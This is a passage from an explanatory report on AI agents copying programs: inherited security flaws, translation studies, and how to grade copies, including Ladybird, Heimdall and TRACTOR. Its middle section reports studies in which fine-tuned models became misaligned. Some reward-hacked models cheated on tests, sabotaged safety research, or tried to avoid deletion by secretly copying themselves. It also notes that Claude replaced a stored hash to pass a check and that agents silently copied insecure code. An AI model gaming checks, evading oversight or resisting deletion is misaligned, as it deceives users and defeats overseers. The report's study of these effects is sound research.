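The models kept most of the flaws, even when translating code with memory errors into Rust. They often failed to use Rust's protections. Chang and colleagues found no new flaws in translations that used only safe Rust. They judged that only 63.3 percent of all translations worked like the original, so some flaws may have disappeared because the translated code was broken.

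The results varied by type of flaw. When a program failed to check its input properly, the translation kept the flaw 81 percent of the time. Translations of code that protected web pages against injected scripts had the highest rate of new flaws, 48.7 percent. In many of those cases, the model left out a step that makes text safe to display. An ordinary page would look the same without that step, so a test that used only harmless text would not reveal the omission.

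Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, got a more favorable result. They took 199 working programs that people or AI assistants had written for five security-related tasks, and had six models translate them into other languages. The share of vulnerable programs was 76.2 percent before translation, according to the labels that came with the programs, and 65.0 percent afterwards.

The share of original programs that were vulnerable is uncertain. Claude Sonnet 4 rated 80.3 percent of them vulnerable, but the paper also counts only 56 of the 199 programs as insecure, or 28 percent. Claude Sonnet 4 also judged the translations, including some of its own, because it was one of the six translators.

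Wu and colleagues report only net changes. If 80 of 100 programs are vulnerable before translation and 65 afterwards, the models may have repaired 15 and damaged none, or repaired 35 and introduced flaws into all 20 that were not vulnerable before.

Much of the improvement came from programs that sign messages, where models often replaced a predictable source of random numbers with a secure one. Comparing outputs would probably miss this correction, since signatures made with random numbers normally differ from one run to the next. Translating out of C also removed overflows, but translations into C often added memory errors.

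The two studies are easier to reconcile if one considers how many programs were vulnerable to begin with. Let v be that share. At the average rates that Chang and colleagues found, the share after translation would be about

0.654v + 0.369(1 − v).

Translation lowers the share of vulnerable programs only when more than about 52 percent of the originals are vulnerable. If 76.2 percent were vulnerable at first, about 59 percent would be vulnerable afterwards, but if only 10 percent were, the share would rise to about 40 percent. This calculation is rough because it ignores new flaws in code that was already vulnerable, and because most software is unlike the code that Chang and colleagues selected. It still shows that a model can make a collection of mostly secure programs less secure overall.

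### Tools that miss the flaws

Developers cannot rely on automatic scanners to find the security holes that output tests miss. Chang and colleagues tried several tools on 60 translations into Python that people had already checked. CodeQL, a widely used scanner, found 29.2 percent of the vulnerable translations. Bandit found 66.7 percent, but half its warnings were wrong. A group of language models acting as judges found 76.0 percent, and 82.6 percent of their warnings were right.

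The scanners did even worse in the study by Wu and colleagues, which used the F1 score. This score combines the share of flaws found with the share of warnings that are right, and its maximum is 1. Claude scored 0.875, CodeQL 0.090 and another scanner, Semgrep, 0.040.

People also found the task difficult. Chang and colleagues showed eight translations to 30 developers, who judged 49.6 percent correctly on average. Senior developers reached 67.2 percent but took more than twice as long as juniors.

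The models in both studies date from 2024 or 2025, and they translated each program without running it. Current agents would probably make fewer mistakes. Running the original would help them correct differences in output, but it would not show them that a file was briefly readable or that a random number was easy to predict.

When an agent copies a program by running it and comparing outputs, its flaws usually fare as follows.

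| Kind of flaw | Example | Copied or lost? | Does output comparison see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw in the visible rules | Zerologon, KRACK | Copied, if the agent follows the rule | Yes, if a test uses the rule |
| Memory error in C | Baron Samedit | Usually lost in safe Rust; new ones possible in C or unsafe Rust | Seldom, because the result may vary |
| Behavior behind a rare trigger | The backdoor in XZ Utils | Lost, unless the agent reads the code or sees a test for it | Almost never, unless the test's author knew the trigger |
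| Timing, permissions and races | Private files briefly readable in uutils | Either; the original's protections may also be lost | Unseen, unless the tester measures more than output |

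## What learning to write flawed code does to a model's other behavior

Rewarding a model for copying bugs and security holes may also change how it behaves on other tasks. It might get better at following instructions, or it might become more willing to give users bad work that scores well. Nobody seems to have tested this for replication training, so the evidence comes by analogy from experiments in which researchers trained models to write insecure code or cheat on programming tests, then looked at how they behaved on other tasks.

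### Insecure code and unrelated questions

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and several other models, meaning they trained them further to imitate example answers. The examples were 6,000 requests for Python code, each with an answer that contained a security hole. The users in the examples had not asked for insecure code, and the answers did not mention the holes.

GPT-4o then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. It praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. How often it appears depends heavily on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that a reported rate of 20 percent comes from eight questions that Betley and colleagues picked afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was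 6 percent. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional misalignment* that the 20 percent rate rose to 65 percent when the prompts resembled coding tasks.

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models, comparing versions of each model trained on insecure code with versions trained on secure code. They asked both versions of DeepSeek-V3.1 to complete the sentence "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". The version trained on secure code wrote "end the friendship", while the one trained on insecure code described threatening the person with a gun. GPT-4o also became misaligned, but only two of the 12 open models, both very large, did so in both training runs.

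Models also tended to learn the task before they became misaligned. In five of the seven affected runs on open models, Schreiber and Goldstein could have avoided misalignment by stopping training early, when the model had learned at least 90 percent of what it would learn about writing insecure code. A model can therefore learn to write flawed code without its other behavior changing much.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They found a pattern of internal activity that is strongest on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give harmful answers, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. They suggest that a model learns to imitate many characters from its training text, and that fine-tuning on insecure code strengthens the ones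 who would write such code.

The blog post *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned* offers a different explanation in its title. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that this explanation is incomplete. They also tested a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. It had a few specific problems but became broadly misaligned only after they fine-tuned it on incorrect answers.

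### Asking for insecure code for a class

Betley and colleagues also trained models on the same insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. These models gave almost no harmful answers to unrelated questions. Betley and colleagues reasoned that an assistant can write a security hole for a class without bad intentions, which is harder to believe of one that puts a hole in a user's program without mentioning it.

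This control matters here because copying a bug can be honest when the user has asked for an exact copy. If a user asks for a program that behaves identically to Excel, an agent whose program returns 29 February 1900 for day 60 is doing what the user asked. Schreiber and Goldstein found that training on insecure code worsened GPT-4o's results most on a test of deception, by 23.1 percentage points. They suggest that the model may treat writing insecure code without disclosing it as a kind of deception. An agent that delivers the exact copy it was asked for has not deceived anyone about what the program does.

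The teacher in the class example knows about the security hole and wants it, but someone who asks for an exact copy of a login program may not know that it ignores capitalization in passwords. If the agent notices the flaw and copies it without saying so, the user is as uninformed as the users in the original insecure examples.

The control model can also give harmful answers when a prompt resembles its training data. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the classroom examples and confirmed that it gave almost no harmful answers to ordinary questions, but 7.1 percent of its answers were harmful when the same questions were put inside a request for class materials. A version trained on secure code stayed near zero with either wording, and GPT-4o trained on the classroom examples reached only 0.3 percent. By analogy, a model might behave well in conversation after replication training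 but badly when a prompt looks like a copying task.

### Inoculation prompting

In October 2025 two groups published a training method based on a similar idea, called inoculation prompting. A developer who has to train a model on flawed examples adds an instruction that asks for the flaw, then leaves the instruction out when people use the model. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, demonstrated it with math answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. A model trained on these answers normally picks up both habits. When every training prompt included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. The researchers think the instruction makes the Spanish less surprising to the model, so training changes its general behavior less.

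Models trained with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" learned to write insecure code but showed hardly any emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein report that the rate for GPT-4.1-mini fell from about 20 percent to about 3 percent. A milder instruction, which told the model that its code "often has a subtle error of some sort", also worked, but a very similar one that mentioned writing code without mentioning errors did not.

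This suggests a weakness in the usual prompt for copying a program. A request for identical behavior implies that the copy should include the bugs but doesn't mention them. To get the benefit of inoculation, a developer might have to tell the agent to reproduce the program's outputs even when they are wrong.

In the other paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Qwen 2 7B, on Python solutions that passed one visible test by returning a fixed answer but failed on other inputs. When the training prompts asked for such solutions, the model later cheated less and wrote more correct solutions than one trained with neutral prompts. With two of the four instructions they tried, it did better than before training, even though every training example was a cheat.

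The method can depend on small details of wording. In an experiment on models that agree too readily with users, Wichers and colleagues found that one instruction became much less effective when they changed "Behave as if" to "Respond as if".

Inoculation can also hide the unwanted behavior without removing it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" instruction. The model later gave harmful answers when a prompt told it to be "maximally truth-seeking". The same prompt had no such effect on the original GPT-4.1 or on a version trained on secure code. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that a prompt is more likely to bring the behavior back if it puts the model in an internal state like the one the training instruction produced. Similar wording predicts this less well, so a developer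 can't easily tell which prompts are risky by reading them.

### Learning to cheat on tests

The models in both papers learned by imitating examples. Replication training would instead use reinforcement learning, as MacDiarmid and colleagues did in a study Anthropic published in November 2025. They studied reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting a fault in the grading instead of doing the task. Claude did something similar in Lewis's decompilation project when it replaced the stored hash.

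MacDiarmid and colleagues told models about ways to cheat, either in prompts or in specially written documents, and then trained them on coding tasks where the cheating worked. The models that learned to cheat also reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with malicious users and tried to sabotage safety research. According to Dubiński and colleagues, further safety training removed the misbehavior from tests that resembled ordinary chats, but up to 70 percent of it remained when the model worked as an agent. They also report that inoculation prompting reduced the misalignment by 75 to 90 percent.

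Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced both the misalignment and the benefit of inoculation. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on 103 programming problems whose tests expected wrong answers, as can happen in exact matching, so a correct solution would fail. The model could pass by returning those wrong answers or by ending the program before the tests ran. Models that learned to do this then did worse on tests of misbehavior, which included opportunities to blackmail someone and to frame a colleague. Other models were told in their training prompts that their only goal was to pass the tests and that reward hacking was acceptable. These models also cheated, but they did about as well on the tests of misbehavior as models that had never learned to cheat.

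An agent copying a buggy program also has to return answers that it may recognize as wrong. Jose and Stastny's result suggests that the effect on its other behavior depends on whether the prompt asked for those answers. They also tried giving general approval beforehand, by training the model on about 56,000 documents that described reward hacking as acceptable. The model then spoke favorably of reward hacking but ended up more misaligned, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that cheated without having seen the documents.

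Other results are weaker. Jose and Stastny mention another replication that found no measurable benefit from inoculation. When Wang and colleagues trained models to cheat on real coding problems, the models did not become broadly misaligned, but they did become more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

### Obeying a request or chasing a score

Replication training might teach a model to follow the stated target, so that it copies bugs when asked for an exact copy and writes correct code when asked for that. The classroom control and the inoculation experiments support this reading. The training might instead teach the model to put its score above what users need, as the models in the reward-hacking experiments seem to have done. The scoring gives some reason to expect this, since an agent loses points for correcting a bug and gains none for reporting it.

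The difference would show only when the request and the tests disagree.

| Request | Tests | A model that obeys the request | A model that puts its score first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match Excel exactly | Require 29 February 1900 for day 60 | Returns 29 February | Returns 29 February |
| Write a correct calendar starting on 1 January 1900 | Recorded from Excel, so they also require 29 February | Returns 1 March and fails | Returns 29 February and passes |
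| Match Excel exactly | Check only that the output contains "1900" | Returns 29 February | May return anything that contains "1900" |

Almost all cases in replication training would be like the one in the first row, where both models do the same thing and get the same reward, so a developer couldn't tell from a high score which of the two they had trained. Loose tests, like those in the last row and some of ProgramBench's, are the most likely to teach a model to put its score first, because they reward shortcuts that the request rules out.

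Learning even harmless shortcuts may change a model's other behavior. *Harmless reward hacks can generalize to misalignment in LLMs* describes models that imitated examples of cheating when little was at stake. They later cheated to win at chess, and in some answers they discussed subjugating humanity or tried to avoid deletion by secretly copying themselves.

Training a model to replicate flawed code on request can also cause harm if the model comes to treat existing code as the target when nobody has asked for a copy. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) found similar behavior in current coding agents. All five agents tested repeated security holes from the surrounding code, even when their instructions warned against copying bugs. On average, they identified the holes they had written in 69.9 percent of later reviews, and they attributed 76.5 percent of their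 insecure choices to following the existing code. An agent's explanation of its own behavior is weak evidence of the cause, but these agents often had enough knowledge to avoid the mistake. Replication training could strengthen this habit without making a model hostile or dishonest.

### How far the analogy holds

Most of these experiments used fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate answers, often ones it did not write. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts, which may make the side effects milder. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1, with an inoculation prompt, to give wrong answers to trivia questions. When they later used the same prompt with unrelated questions, 11.6 percent of the model's answers were harmful if it had learned from its own wrong answers, compared with 21.6 percent if it had learned from another model's. But OpenAI's o3-mini still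 became misaligned when Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward it for insecure code or bad advice, even though its only feedback was a score.

The security holes in Betley and colleagues' examples also looked deliberate, whereas most bugs in real programs are accidents. A mistake about leap years is unlikely to make a model imitate a malicious character. But Tan and colleagues found some emergent misalignment even in models that they had trained only to express harmless, unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. The style of the examples may also matter. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) concludes that a text's relevance to misalignment is not enough to cause it, and that the structure of the answers or the phrasing typical of a model also plays an important role. In replication training, the model would write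 the code itself while reproducing bugs that people had made.

Bugs would also be much rarer in replication training than in the original fine-tuning data, where every answer was insecure. Wang and colleagues mixed secure and insecure code and found only mild misalignment when 75 percent of the code was insecure. Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations and found that this partly hid the misalignment. With 20 percent insecure code, GPT-4o gave harmful answers to fewer than 0.4 percent of plain questions, but to 22.3 percent when the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string. They still found misalignment with this format when only 5 percent of the data was insecure code.

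Only a tiny share of a program's tests may reward copying a bug, but a large share of the programs a model writes in replication training may contain at least one copied bug. It is unclear which share matters for the model's other behavior.

The reward for copying a rare bug would matter most near the end of training, when the model's copies are almost perfect. In Schreiber and Goldstein's fine-tuning runs, misalignment also appeared late, after the models had learned most of the task. A developer who tested a model's other behavior only early in training, or only with ordinary questions, could therefore miss a change that appears later or in prompts that resemble copying tasks.

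## Deciding which differences from the original to allow

Developers who don't want a copy to repeat every bug, or a model to learn to repeat them, must let the copy differ from the original. But a mistake in the copy is also a difference, so they need a way to tell repairs from mistakes. They can postpone all repairs until the copy matches, prove that the two programs are equivalent except under stated conditions, leave some tests out of the score, or change how they calculate it.

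### Matching first and fixing later

In February 2026 Andreas Kling, founder of the web browser Ladybird, used the coding agents Claude Code and Codex to move part of its JavaScript engine from C++ to Rust. The engine runs the programs in web pages, and this part turns their source code into bytecode, a list of simple instructions for the rest of the engine. Kling required the new version to produce exactly the same bytecode as the old one (Kling, 2026, *Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI*). The port took about two weeks instead of several months by hand, and produced about 25,000 lines of Rust. It caused no new failures in 52,898 tests from the standard JavaScript suite or in 12,461 of Ladybird's own.

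Kling's requirement was stricter than users needed. Two versions can keep temporary values in different registers, which are numbered storage slots, and still run every web page the same way. Kling made the Rust version imitate how the C++ version chose registers, even though this made the code harder to read. Exact matching also made checking simple, because nobody had to decide whether a difference mattered. Kling added a mode in which Ladybird ran both versions together and stopped at any difference. Kling then browsed the web in this mode.

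The developers first had to make the C++ version predictable, because some of its choices varied between runs. They made it sort names alphabetically and always take the lowest-numbered free register. In a note in Ladybird's *Commit graph* (2026), they explain that checking is much easier "if we can expect identical output from both pipelines".

Suppose a programmer ports a program and repairs its bugs at the same time, and a comparison then shows 100 differences. Some are successful repairs, some are mistakes in the port, and some are repairs that went wrong, so someone has to investigate all 100. If the programmer only ports the program, none of the differences should be there. Once the port matches, the programmer can make one repair and compare the result with the version before it. A team that had matched Excel's calendar and then moved its start date to 31 December 1899 should see different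 dates for days 1 to 60 and nowhere else. If a date in 2006 also changed, the team would know that the repair was faulty. (pret's lists of optional fixes for Pokémon games keep repairs separate from matching code in a similar way.)

GitHub's *Scientist* (2015) describes the company's tool for comparing old and new code on its users' real requests. The tool runs both versions in random order, records any difference and always returns the old version's result, so a mistake in the new code does not reach users. Real requests can involve faulty data left behind by old bugs, which a programmer writing tests would be unlikely to think of. Users come to rely on whatever the system does with that data. Programmers can set Scientist to ignore differences they already know about. It is unsuitable for code that changes stored data, because the new version's changes could affect the old one.

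In one case, GitHub used Scientist while replacing the code that merges two versions of a project. The old code was a script built on the version-control program Git, and the new code used libgit2, a separate reimplementation of much of Git. According to GitHub's *Move Fast and Fix Things*, the comparison began with 1 percent of requests. Most differences occurred because the old code timed out and the new code did not, and GitHub ignored these. Others came from timestamps, and disappeared once the old and new code received the same time.

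The remaining differences included three that required someone to work out which program was wrong.

| What happened | Which program was wrong | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Git merged two versions when one had deleted a file and the other had changed its permissions; libgit2 reported a conflict | Git | The old merge method did not handle this case |
| Git accepted a file with 768 conflicts; libgit2 reported a conflict | Git | The number of conflicts went through an exit code that keeps only the remainder after division by 256, and 768 is 3 × 256, so the script read it as 0 |
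| Git merged a file easily; libgit2 reported thousands of conflicts | libgit2 | Its developers had left out a step in finding the versions' common ancestor |

GitHub's programmers fixed both bugs in Git, added the missing step to libgit2, and continued until the two versions agreed on every request for 24 hours. If they had treated Git, the reference program, as always right, they would have had to make libgit2 accept a file with 768 conflicts. They were able to avoid this because they could change Git and could easily recognize the faulty result, since the supposedly merged file still contained the markers that Git inserts around conflicts.

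The main risk of postponing repairs is that nobody makes them later. GitHub (2023) later replaced libgit2 with a newer merge engine from Git and compared old and new results again. To match libgit2, GitHub turned off the new engine's detection of renamed folders. In Git's *merge-ort*, a note on a later bug fix, Elijah Newren, who wrote the engine, recalls that this "temporary" arrangement "lasted years longer than intended". The setting also turned off a cache that a bug in Git depended on, so GitHub did not encounter the bug while the setting was in place.

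Ladybird's developers moved on from the original code much faster. According to Ladybird (2026), they deleted the roughly 20,000 lines of old C++ in March and could then start cleaning up code they had kept for compatibility.

### Equivalence with exceptions

Heimdall, one of the C-to-Rust translators that Hassnain surveyed, tries to repair programs as it translates them. It translates eBPF programs, small programs that administrators load into the Linux kernel to filter network traffic or record what other programs do. The kernel checks each one for unsafe memory access and endless loops before running it, but many other bugs pass this check.

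*HEIMDALL* (Dasu, Santra and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model writes the Rust version, which has to compile, pass the kernel's check and follow a set of rules against risky code. Heimdall then runs both compiled programs with symbols in place of actual inputs, which gives a formula for the result of every possible path. A solver, a program that analyzes formulas, searches for an input on which the results differ. If it proves there is none, the programs are equivalent within Heimdall's model of the kernel. Otherwise it produces an input that shows the difference.

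A literal translation keeps the C program's bugs, but Aya, the Rust library that Heimdall uses, often removes them because its functions do not allow the same mistakes. When the two versions differ, the solver cannot distinguish a mistranslation by the model from a repair. Heimdall could therefore restore a bug if it always forced the Rust version to match, or hide a mistranslation if it accepted every difference.

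Part of Heimdall's answer is to require equivalence only under certain conditions. For a copy C and a reference program R, the requirement is

if x is safe, then C(x) = R(x).

An input is safe if every call the program makes to the kernel's helper functions succeeds. Heimdall also treats memory the program has not written to as if it contained zeros.

These conditions let the Rust version of bashreadline, a program that records the commands people type, differ from the C version. The C version reports each command in an 84-byte record but does not clear the record first. After a short command such as "ls", the rest of the record still contains old kernel data, including addresses that Linux randomizes to make attacks harder. The Rust version fills the record with zeros. If unwritten memory counts as zero, the two programs are equivalent, so the Rust version need not reproduce the leak.

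Bugs that affect ordinary runs need a different approach. The program biostacks should request a 16-byte command name from the kernel, but a stray "&" in the C code makes it request only 8 bytes, so it cuts longer names short. The function in Aya always returns all 16. The two programs therefore differ on safe inputs, and a language model decides whether the original has a bug or the translation is wrong. If it decides the translation is wrong, it revises the Rust automatically. If it decides the original has a bug, Heimdall stops and reports the bug for a developer to accept or reject. To get a proof for such a program, someone first has to repair the C version, as GitHub's programmers did with Git.

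Dasu and colleagues ran Heimdall with Claude Opus 4.6 on 115 programs and proved 109 translations equivalent, at an average cost of $3.04 each. They partly proved three more, and the other three were too complex for the solver. The checks made a large difference. In a comparison on 51 programs, translations by four ordinary coding agents always compiled, but only 6 to 11 of each agent's were equivalent to the original.

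The differences exposed eight bugs in the original programs, and a separate analysis of Katran, Meta's software for distributing network traffic, found a ninth. The worst leak was in filetop, which copied about 4 kilobytes of kernel memory along with each file name. Another program, BMC, returned 2 to let network data through, but for that kind of program 2 means "drop". In Katran, someone had typed "=", which changes a value, instead of "==", which compares two values. Developers have fixed all the bugs except the one in BMC, whose project has been inactive since 2021.

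### How reliable the model's verdicts are

All eight bugs that Heimdall reported in the main run were real, which suggests that it seldom reports a bug where the original is correct. The run does not show how many bugs Heimdall missed, so Dasu and colleagues made 34 test programs and planted one bug in each of 16. Heimdall found 13 of the 16 bugs and reported none in the 18 correct programs.

These numbers are small, so the 95 percent confidence intervals are wide. They run from about 54 to 96 percent for the share of bugs found and from 0 to about 19 percent for false alarms.

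The model never judged the three missed bugs because the solver found no difference between the C and Rust versions. In one program, the C code was meant to send a 16-byte public record but sent the entire 32-byte record containing it, including private kernel addresses. Aya uses the data's type to determine how much to send, and the model chose the type for the entire record. The Rust version therefore leaked the same addresses, and the solver correctly proved it equivalent. Heimdall found bugs of this kind only when the model happened to write a translation that didn't reproduce them.

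If the model wrongly attributes a difference to a bug in the original, Heimdall stops and a developer can notice the mistake. A wrong verdict against the translation is harder to notice, because the model may revise the Rust until it reproduces the original's bug. Heimdall could then prove the two programs equivalent and report no bug to the developer. The rules against risky code prevent some of these cases, but they would not stop the model from copying an ordinary calculation mistake.

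The solver confirms that the programs differ, but they also differ when the translation is wrong. Only the model's verdict separates a mistranslation from a repair, so a weaker model could produce more false reports. Dasu and colleagues argue that the solver protects against false reports, so "precision holds regardless of the model". Their main comparison of models does not test this, because they had already removed the bugs that Opus 4.6 found before they ran the other models.

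They tested the equivalence checker more thoroughly than the verdicts. The checker caught all 119 small changes to compiled programs that altered their behavior. The test with planted bugs does not give an error rate for individual verdicts, because it counts one outcome per program and a model may judge several differences before reaching that outcome.

Heimdall receives no description of what a program is for. Dasu and colleagues partly avoid this problem with requirements that they consider valid whatever the program's purpose, such as never sending out memory the program has not filled. But none of these requirements covers the length of a command name, so to judge biostacks, the model had to infer from the code that the program's author wanted the full name.

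### Leaving marked tests out of the score

A tester can also decide in advance which behavior a copy does not have to reproduce. TRACTOR, a program run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, aims to automate translation from C to Rust. *TRACTOR Benchmark for Evaluating C to Rust Translators* (Okhravi, Ogden and colleagues, 2026) describes how MIT Lincoln Laboratory tests the translations. A translation has to produce the same output, error messages and exit code as the C program compiled with LLVM. If the C program always gives the same result on the test machine, the translation should match it, even if the result comes from undefined behavior. Okhravi and colleagues summarize this as "C means what LLVM does".

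In practice, the automatic score excludes tests labeled has_ub. Test authors can add this label to describe any undefined behavior that a test triggers. People assess these tests separately and informally. For the overflowing C program described earlier, a translation would have to return −147,483,648 in an unlabeled test, but could return anything in a labeled one without losing points.

The label works only if someone recognizes the undefined behavior. If the person writing a test misses it, the translation has to reproduce whatever the original happened to do. If that person labels too many tests, mistranslations go unnoticed, because skipping a test allows a crash as well as a sensible repair. Automatic checks can also miss undefined behavior, as Hassnain's did.

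Okhravi and colleagues also rank the ways a translator can treat undefined behavior. It can keep the behavior, change it, add error handling, or rely on Rust's own checks to stop the program. They conclude that the best choice is "unclear", but that changing behavior silently and "without developer intervention" seems the most dangerous. They consider keeping the behavior better because the translation at least matches the original, so by this standard a silent correction can be worse than a copied bug.

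Testers also disagree about behavior that C defines but programs rarely show. If a C program requests memory with the function calloc and none is available, it receives a null value and can continue. The usual Rust replacement stops the program. *C-to-Rust Translation Validation at the LLVM IR Level via AI-Assisted Refinement Proof* reports that R2C2 found three genuine errors in 519 translations, two of which were this difference. R2C2's developers acknowledge that someone might reasonably accept the difference, since memory rarely runs out and the Rust code is written in the normal way. If they had assumed that requests for memory always succeed, they would have counted only one error.

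Whether that assumption is reasonable depends on the program. A small command that prints the date can stop when memory runs out. But a photo editor might use the null value to cancel an operation, warn the user and keep the unsaved picture open. A translation that stopped instead would lose the picture.

Testers who exclude too little get false alarms. VERT's checks reported differences in 120 translations that R2C2 had proved correct. In 65 of these cases, VERT used invalid inputs, such as an array with the wrong length. In another 32, it required identical results where R2C2 allows differences, for instance where the C program had undefined behavior and the Rust program stopped with an error. R2C2's developers avoided many invalid inputs by choosing restrictions for each program by hand, such as "only positive integers" or "the list is not empty". In doing so, they also judged how people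 are meant to use the program.

### Changing how the score works

A grader can make a test count for less instead of leaving it out. The critic who questioned ProgramBench's hidden tests suggested giving a very important test a weight of 100 and a test of an obscure feature a weight of 1. The score would be the total weight of the tests passed divided by the total weight of all tests.

Suppose 70 of a program's 770 tests have a weight of 100 and the other 700 have a weight of 1. The total is 7,700, so an agent that fails one low-weight test by correcting a quirk in an obscure feature loses about 0.013 percent of the score, instead of 0.13 percent with equal weights. But if the grader requires every test to pass, the weights have no effect.

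Somebody also has to choose the weights, and how often people use a feature is a poor guide to how much harm its failure can do. For example, Next.js's rule against saving pages for logged-in users might get a low weight because it was undocumented and applies only to certain requests. An agent could then omit the rule with almost no effect on its score, even though this would expose private pages.

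The critic also proposed testing whether software that depends on the original still works with the copy. One example was a C compiler written by Claude, which its developers tested by checking whether it could build a working Linux kernel. Such tests accept any difference that does not break the dependent software, such as a changed error message that no other program reads. They therefore come close to requiring the copy to keep a bug only if other software depends on it. But testers can run only the software they have, and many of the programs and files that depend on a quirk are private. If dependent software breaks because it relied on a security hole, the testers still have to decide whether to restore the hole.

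Another suggestion was to replace the fixed tests with an adversary, a language model that sees the code of both programs and searches for an input on which they differ. The copy passes if the adversary finds none. An adversary could find rare quirks that hundreds of random tests would miss, so by itself it makes matching stricter. It could also find differences that nobody cares about, such as the last digit of a rounded number. A stronger model might also reject a copy that a weaker one had accepted. Heimdall's solver is an unusually thorough adversary, and it still needed a separate judge to decide which program was wrong.

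Some research groups accept a copy that agrees with the original almost all the time. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* describes eight projects from a field report by OpenAI and academic partners. In one, agents rewrote STAR, a program that finds where short pieces of genetic sequence belong in a genome. On 10,000 pieces from yeast cells, the new version agreed with STAR for 99.815 percent of single pieces and 99.883 percent of pairs. These rates don't show which program was right when the two disagreed, or whether the differences were concentrated in one part of the genome. If all the differences were in one gene, they would matter a great deal to someone studying it.

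High agreement can also hide a mistake. In another of the projects, agents rewrote bayesm, a statistics package, and the agreement tests missed a bug in one of its methods. The researchers found it by running the method on thousands of artificial datasets for which they knew the right answers. This check did not depend on the old program, but it was possible only because they knew what the method was supposed to calculate.

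### The false leap day under each rule

Exact matching and its alternatives treat the two repairs of Excel's calendar very differently. Calc's repair changes only the first 60 dates, while the other, which keeps 1 January 1900 as day 1, changes every date from day 60 onward.

| Rule | Calc's repair | Repair that keeps 1 January 1900 as day 1 | What someone has to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Fails on 60 day numbers | Fails on 2,958,406 day numbers | Nothing about the calendar |
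| Match first, fix later | Allowed after the copy matches | Allowed after the copy matches | Which repair to make, if any |
| Equivalence from day 61 onward | Passes | Fails | That modern dates must stay the same |
| Skip tests marked for day 60 | Fails on days 1 to 59 | Fails from day 61 onward | That only day 60 is wrong |
| Weight dates by how often they appear in worksheets | Loses almost nothing | Loses almost everything | Whose worksheets to count |
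| Test existing worksheets | Passes unless they use dates before March 1900 | Fails if they display later dates | Which worksheets to test |
| Adversary with access to both programs | Fails if the adversary tries days 1 to 60 | Fails if the adversary tries almost any day | Which differences to forgive |

Some of these rules also accept bad copies. The rule that requires equivalence from day 61 onward would pass a copy that showed 1 January 1800 for each of the first 60 days. The rule that skips only day 60 rejects both repairs but accepts a copy that reports an error on that day and matches Excel on every other day. That copy would have no false leap day, but its weekdays for January and February 1900 would still be wrong.

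Copying the false leap day carries no penalty under any of these rules, unless the team that matches first later decides to repair it. The other rules may permit a repair, but they do not reward one unless someone changes the expected answer, either in the tests or by repairing the reference program.

The right repair depends on the user. Calc's repair suits the accountant with thirty years of worksheets, but not a historian whose worksheet lists only letters from January and February 1900. It would move each of the historian's dates back by a day, while the other repair would keep the dates and correct their weekdays. Unlike a tester who requires an exact match, one who wants to allow a repair has to know, or guess, which of these people will use the copy before choosing the condition, the label or the weights.
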